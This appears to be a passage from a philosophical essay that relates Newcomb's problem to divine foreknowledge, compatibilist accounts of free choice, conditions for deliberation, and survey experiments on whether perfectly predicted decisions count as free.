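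In 1965 the philosopher Nelson Pike gave an argument that avoids this slip. Applied to the boxes, it runs as follows:

1. Long ago, God believed that you would take one box today.
2. God cannot be mistaken, so if you took both boxes, God would not have held that belief.
3. Nobody can now do anything that would require the past to have been different.
4. Therefore you can't take both boxes.

Alvin Plantinga answered in 1986 with an idea from the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. The statement "God believed long ago that you would take one box today" is partly about today. Its truth depends on what you do, so it isn't fixed in the way a statement purely about the past is. This reply doesn't obviously help with Newcomb's problem, because "there is a million in the box" isn't about anything that happens after the box is filled.

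Plantinga also gave an example for such facts. Last Saturday a colony of ants moved into Paul's garden. Mowing the lawn this afternoon would destroy the colony, which God wants to survive. God foresaw that Paul would not mow and so let the ants move in. If Paul had been going to mow, God would have foreseen that and kept them out. Paul is free to mow, and if he did, the ants would never have moved in.

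William Lane Craig applied this reasoning to Newcomb's problem in 1987 and recommended taking one box. He distinguished changing the past, which is impossible, from having the power to act in a way that would have gone with a different past. A chooser facing an infallible Predictor has that power over the million, and she has it without causing anything to happen earlier. (Plantinga and Craig don't think freedom is compatible with determinism. They defend only the parallel claim about foreknowledge.)

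Critics such as John Martin Fischer reply that a person can only add to the past as it actually was. If the ants are already in the garden, all of Paul's real options start from a garden with ants in it, so none of them includes God having kept the ants away. Paul can see the ants as he takes out the mower, just as the chooser in front of transparent boxes can see the million. Saying that he "can" mow, but that the ants would then never have come, sounds more like describing a different Paul than something this one can do. Anyone who finds this persuasive will probably take both boxes, and anyone who sides with Craig will take one. The debate about foreknowledge therefore repeats the disagreement about the boxes and can't settle it.

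Pike's argument also works only if the Predictor cannot be wrong. If the Predictor is right only 99 percent of the time, the chooser can take both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing without any change to the past, and the forecast would be mistaken. A fallible Predictor therefore gives us no reason to think that she has only one option. As Neal replied to Pollock, any threat to her freedom would come from the causes of her choice.

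Some compatibilists would accept Pike's conclusion and still call her free. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known argument for this in 1969, and it relies on a predictor. Suppose Black wants Jones to take both boxes. Black watches for a sign that Jones is about to settle on one box, and will interfere with Jones's brain if he sees it. Jones decides on both boxes for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems to have acted freely.

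The philosophers Robert Kane and David Widerker later asked how reliable the sign is. If it guarantees what Jones will decide, something had already determined his decision, and an incompatibilist won't agree that he acted freely. If it doesn't, Jones could still have decided on one box after Black had checked. The example therefore won't persuade many people who think that determinism removes freedom, but it does show that a predictor who doesn't intervene, even one ready to, adds nothing to the causes of the choice.

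### Two meanings of "could have chosen otherwise"

Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, suggests that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they mean different things by a free choice. He defines two notions:

- *Independent free choice*: nothing the agent couldn't have caused depends on her choice. Whatever she had done, the forecast would have been the same. Her choice is also statistically uncorrelated with the forecast.
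- *Contingent free choice*: the agent could have acted otherwise, meaning that for each of her options there is a possible world in which she takes it. The past, including the forecast, may be different in that world.

In symbols, let A be one of her options and Q any fact outside the reach of her choice, and write A > Q for "if she did A, Q would be true". Independent free choice requires that, for every option A,

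Q is true if and only if A > Q.

Contingent free choice drops this requirement. It therefore leaves room for the further assumption that the Predictor is right in every possible world, so that for every option A,

A > the Predictor forecast A.

A chooser who reasons with the independent notion takes both boxes, and one who reasons with the contingent notion and the further assumption takes one. Fourny considers both rational and sees no paradox. He calls contingent free choice a compatibilist notion and says it gives the agent a counterfactual power over the past, much like the power Craig claimed for a chooser facing an infallible Predictor. Fourny's interest is in physics, where proofs that quantum measurements can't be predicted any better usually assume that experimenters have independent free choice.

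He shows the difference with a game. Peter, a baker, can give Mary a loaf, and Mary can then pay for it or not.

| Outcome | Peter's payoff | Mary's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peter keeps the loaf | 0 | 0 |
| Peter gives it and Mary pays | 1 | 1 |
| Peter gives it and Mary doesn't pay | −1 | 2 |

If Mary's choice is independent, she won't pay once she has the loaf. Peter works this out and keeps it, so neither gains anything. If Peter foresees her choice in every possible world, she can't get the loaf without paying, because he would have foreseen that and kept it. She therefore pays, and both do better.

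Fourny (2017) points out in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* that believing others foresee what we do is enough to influence our choices. Someone who sincerely believes that others can predict her actions is less likely to betray anyone, whether or not she is right.

It is harder to say why Mary should pay when she already has the loaf. Fourny answers that if she didn't pay, Peter would have known and she would never have had it. But she does have it, so she is comparing paying with a situation that she can see is not hers. Paul had the same difficulty with the ants.

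Fourny's account of the two-boxer is too demanding for the same reason as Wolpert and Benford's. He includes statistical independence in the two-boxer's notion of freedom, but she needs to claim only that the forecast would have been the same whatever she did.

A critic of compatibilism will instead object that contingent free choice is too easy to satisfy. A thermostat switches on an hour earlier in a possible world where it is set differently, and nobody thinks this makes it free. The critic wants the agent to be able to do otherwise given the same past, but the past can differ in Fourny's other worlds. His definition removes one obstacle to calling a predicted choice free, but it needs a further condition to distinguish agents from things like thermostats.

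### Whether someone certain of an act can still decide

On another view, a prediction interferes with a choice only if it makes the chooser certain of what she will do. Carl Ginet argued in 1962 that a person can't know what she will decide before she decides it, because deciding means going from being uncertain about what one will do to being certain. If she already knows, she has either decided or has nothing to decide. Richard Taylor argued in 1964 that a person who knows what she is going to do also can't deliberate about whether to do it. On this view, even an omniscient being couldn't deliberate about its own acts.

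Ginet concluded from this that decisions have no causes. If they did, he thought, a person could in principle learn the causes and work out his decision in advance, which Ginet held to be impossible.

That conclusion doesn't follow. What the box with two lights does is also caused, even though someone can predict it correctly only if the forecast isn't given to the box as input. If Ginet is right about deciding, there is a limit on what an agent can know about himself while he is still undecided, and that limit is compatible with determinism.

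Later philosophers asked what a person must leave open in order to deliberate. In 1986, Tomis Kapitan held that a deliberator must presume that each act is open to him, meaning that neither doing it nor failing to do it follows from what he already believes. A determinist can easily meet this condition, because he believes that his action is already settled but doesn't know what it will be.

Derk Pereboom added a second condition in 2008. In simplified form, his two conditions are:

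- *Openness*: the agent isn't certain that she will do any of the acts she is considering, or certain that she won't, and she sees no conflict between any of them and what she takes as settled.
- *Efficacy*: she believes that if her deliberation led her to judge one act best, she would normally do it on that basis.

A case from Peter van Inwagen shows why openness isn't enough. Someone in a room with two doors knows that one of them is locked, but not which. As far as she knows, she could leave by either. She can deliberate about which door to try, but she can't sensibly deliberate about which door to leave by, because one of the two decisions would have no effect.

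Neither condition requires determinism to be false. Pereboom nonetheless doubts that people have free will in the sense most important to philosophers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Free Will* describes that sense as the control people need to be morally responsible, that is, to deserve praise or blame regardless of any good that praising or blaming them might do. In Pereboom's view, an agent can deliberate rationally in a deterministic world and still not deserve blame in this sense for what she does. His conditions therefore describe how a decision looks to the person making it, and don't settle whether she deserves praise or blame for it.

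### An agent that knows its own reasons

A hypothetical chooser, Nora, studied Newcomb's problem last year and found the argument for taking both boxes convincing. She knows that she still finds it convincing and that she wants the money. When she enters the room, she is certain that she will take both boxes, and she does.

Ginet would say, plausibly, that Nora decided last year and has nothing left to decide, but this doesn't make her act any less free. People do many things without deliberating because they already know their reasons, such as refusing to betray a friend, and we usually give them full credit. Nora's forecast is correct because of her reasons, and it would change if they did. If she discovered that the notes in the $1,000 box were counterfeit, she would see no point in taking the box and would stop predicting that she would take it. The volunteer whose implanted chip sends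 her for a walk is just as certain about what she will do, but her certainty rests on what the neuroscientists have told her, so a good reason to stay at her desk would change neither the forecast nor the walk.

In a second, harder version of the case, Nora has never thought about the problem but knows from long experience how she reasons. She is certain that she will spend an hour on it and then take both boxes, though she hasn't yet worked out why. By Pereboom's openness condition, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to take one box or both. Yet her prediction assumes that she will go through the arguments. If she skips them because she already knows the result, she is treating herself the way McDermott's robot R treated the other robot, C.

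She can spend the hour like a student who has looked up the answer but still wants to know how to get it. Ginet could reply that she is finding out why to take both boxes, not deciding whether to, and that may be right. But at the end of the hour, she takes both boxes because the argument convinced her, and she would have acted differently if she had found a mistake in it. She meets the efficacy condition throughout, although she fails the openness condition from the start.

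The efficacy condition therefore seems closer to what matters for freedom. An agent who is certain what she will do has one less reason to deliberate, because she no longer needs to find that out. She still controls her act as long as her conclusion would guide it and she would give up the forecast if her reasoning went the other way. She loses that control if she would keep the forecast whatever she concluded, as happens to the alcoholic who expects to drink because he always has.

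### What people say about perfectly predicted decisions

Writers who think prediction threatens freedom often claim to describe what everybody believes. Sam Harris argued in 2012 that if a brain scanner let other people report what you were about to think and do, it would expose your feeling of freedom as an illusion. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether most people would agree.

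In their story, a woman named Jill wears a scanner in a lightweight cap for a month. Neuroscientists use it to predict all her decisions, including how she votes, with 100 percent accuracy before she is aware of them. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict this too.

*Obama's BRAIN and Free Will* (Nahmias, 2015) summarises the answers of students at Georgia State University. Eighty percent thought that such technology was possible. At least three quarters said that Jill had free will, and that people would still have free will and moral responsibility if the technology existed. They answered differently only when the neuroscientists in the story could also alter her brain activity. The results were similar when the story stressed that the mind is physical, and when mind-readers made the predictions without a scanner.

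Nahmias and Thompson's *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* gives figures for a version in which the scientists can't influence Jill. Of the 147 students who took the survey, 122 passed its checks for careful reading.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Jill voted for Governor of her own free will | 91% |
| Jill was responsible for how she voted for Governor | 90.2% |
| What Jill did during the experiment was "up to her" | 86.9% |
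| If this technology existed, people would not have free will | 12.3% |
| If this technology existed, people would not be morally responsible | 18.9% |

Nahmias and Thompson explain this by suggesting that most people are "theory-lite", meaning that they are sure people make choices for reasons but have no firm view about what underlies those choices. In a separate sample of 330 people, chosen to match the American population, 82 percent agreed that each person has a non-physical essence, but only 30 percent agreed that people without souls would lack free will. On Nahmias's own compatibilist reading, the brain activity that the scanner detects is what Jill's reasoning consists of, so predicting her vote from it doesn't mean that her reasons had no effect.

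In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2015) repeated the experiment online with American adults and got the same main result. They analysed answers from 102 people. Among those who read that the scientists had only predicted Jill's vote, 94 percent said that she chose freely, compared with none of those who read that the scientists had manipulated it.

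They suspected that people were calling Jill free because those people didn't accept that the prediction was certain, so they then asked whether she could have done anything else. In a second story, she presses a button with her left or right hand. The table gives the percentage who said she could have done something else, among people who had called the predicted choice free and among people who had called the manipulated choice unfree.

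| Question about Jill | Vote, predicted | Vote, manipulated | Button, predicted | Button, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could she have chosen differently after the brain activity occurred? | 69% | 12% | 24% | 29% |
| Could she have chosen differently once she became aware of her choice? | 81% | 26% | 51% | 22% |
| Could she have changed her mind at that point? | 84% | 21% | 62% | 28% |

Rose and colleagues conclude that most people who call Jill free have replaced the story they were given with one in which her decision was still undetermined. If so, these people's answers don't show that they think freedom is compatible with perfect prediction.

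Some people who said that Jill could have changed her mind in the voting booth may have understood the story correctly. A compatibilist can say this and mean that she would have changed her mind if she had seen a reason to, and Nahmias's story mentions that she sometimes does change her mind at the last second. The first row of the table also only partly supports the theory, since few people thought that Jill could have used the other hand after the brain activity had occurred, whether the scientists had predicted her choice or manipulated it.

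A later experiment with 68 people is harder to explain away. In the story Rose and colleagues used, scientists can tell from brain activity like Jill's, with 100 percent accuracy, that a person will use her left hand. Participants were asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use her right hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 5.23 among people who had read about prediction and 3.12 among people who had read about manipulation. Those who agreed that she could seem not to have accepted the forecast as certain.

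In a final test, 105 people imagined that the universe was recreated exactly as it was just before Jill chose, and estimated the chance that she would now use her right hand. Sixty-nine percent of those who had read about prediction gave an answer other than 0 or 100, which implies that the same past could lead to either choice. But so did 48 percent of those who had read about manipulation, and Rose and colleagues accept that the recreated universe is technically consistent with indeterminism.

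The surveys are good evidence that people still call a choice free when they read that someone predicted it perfectly. They are weaker evidence that ordinary people are compatibilists, because many respondents seem to imagine that Jill has more than one possible future. None of the experiments used a story in which the person knew the prediction before choosing, or had made it herself.
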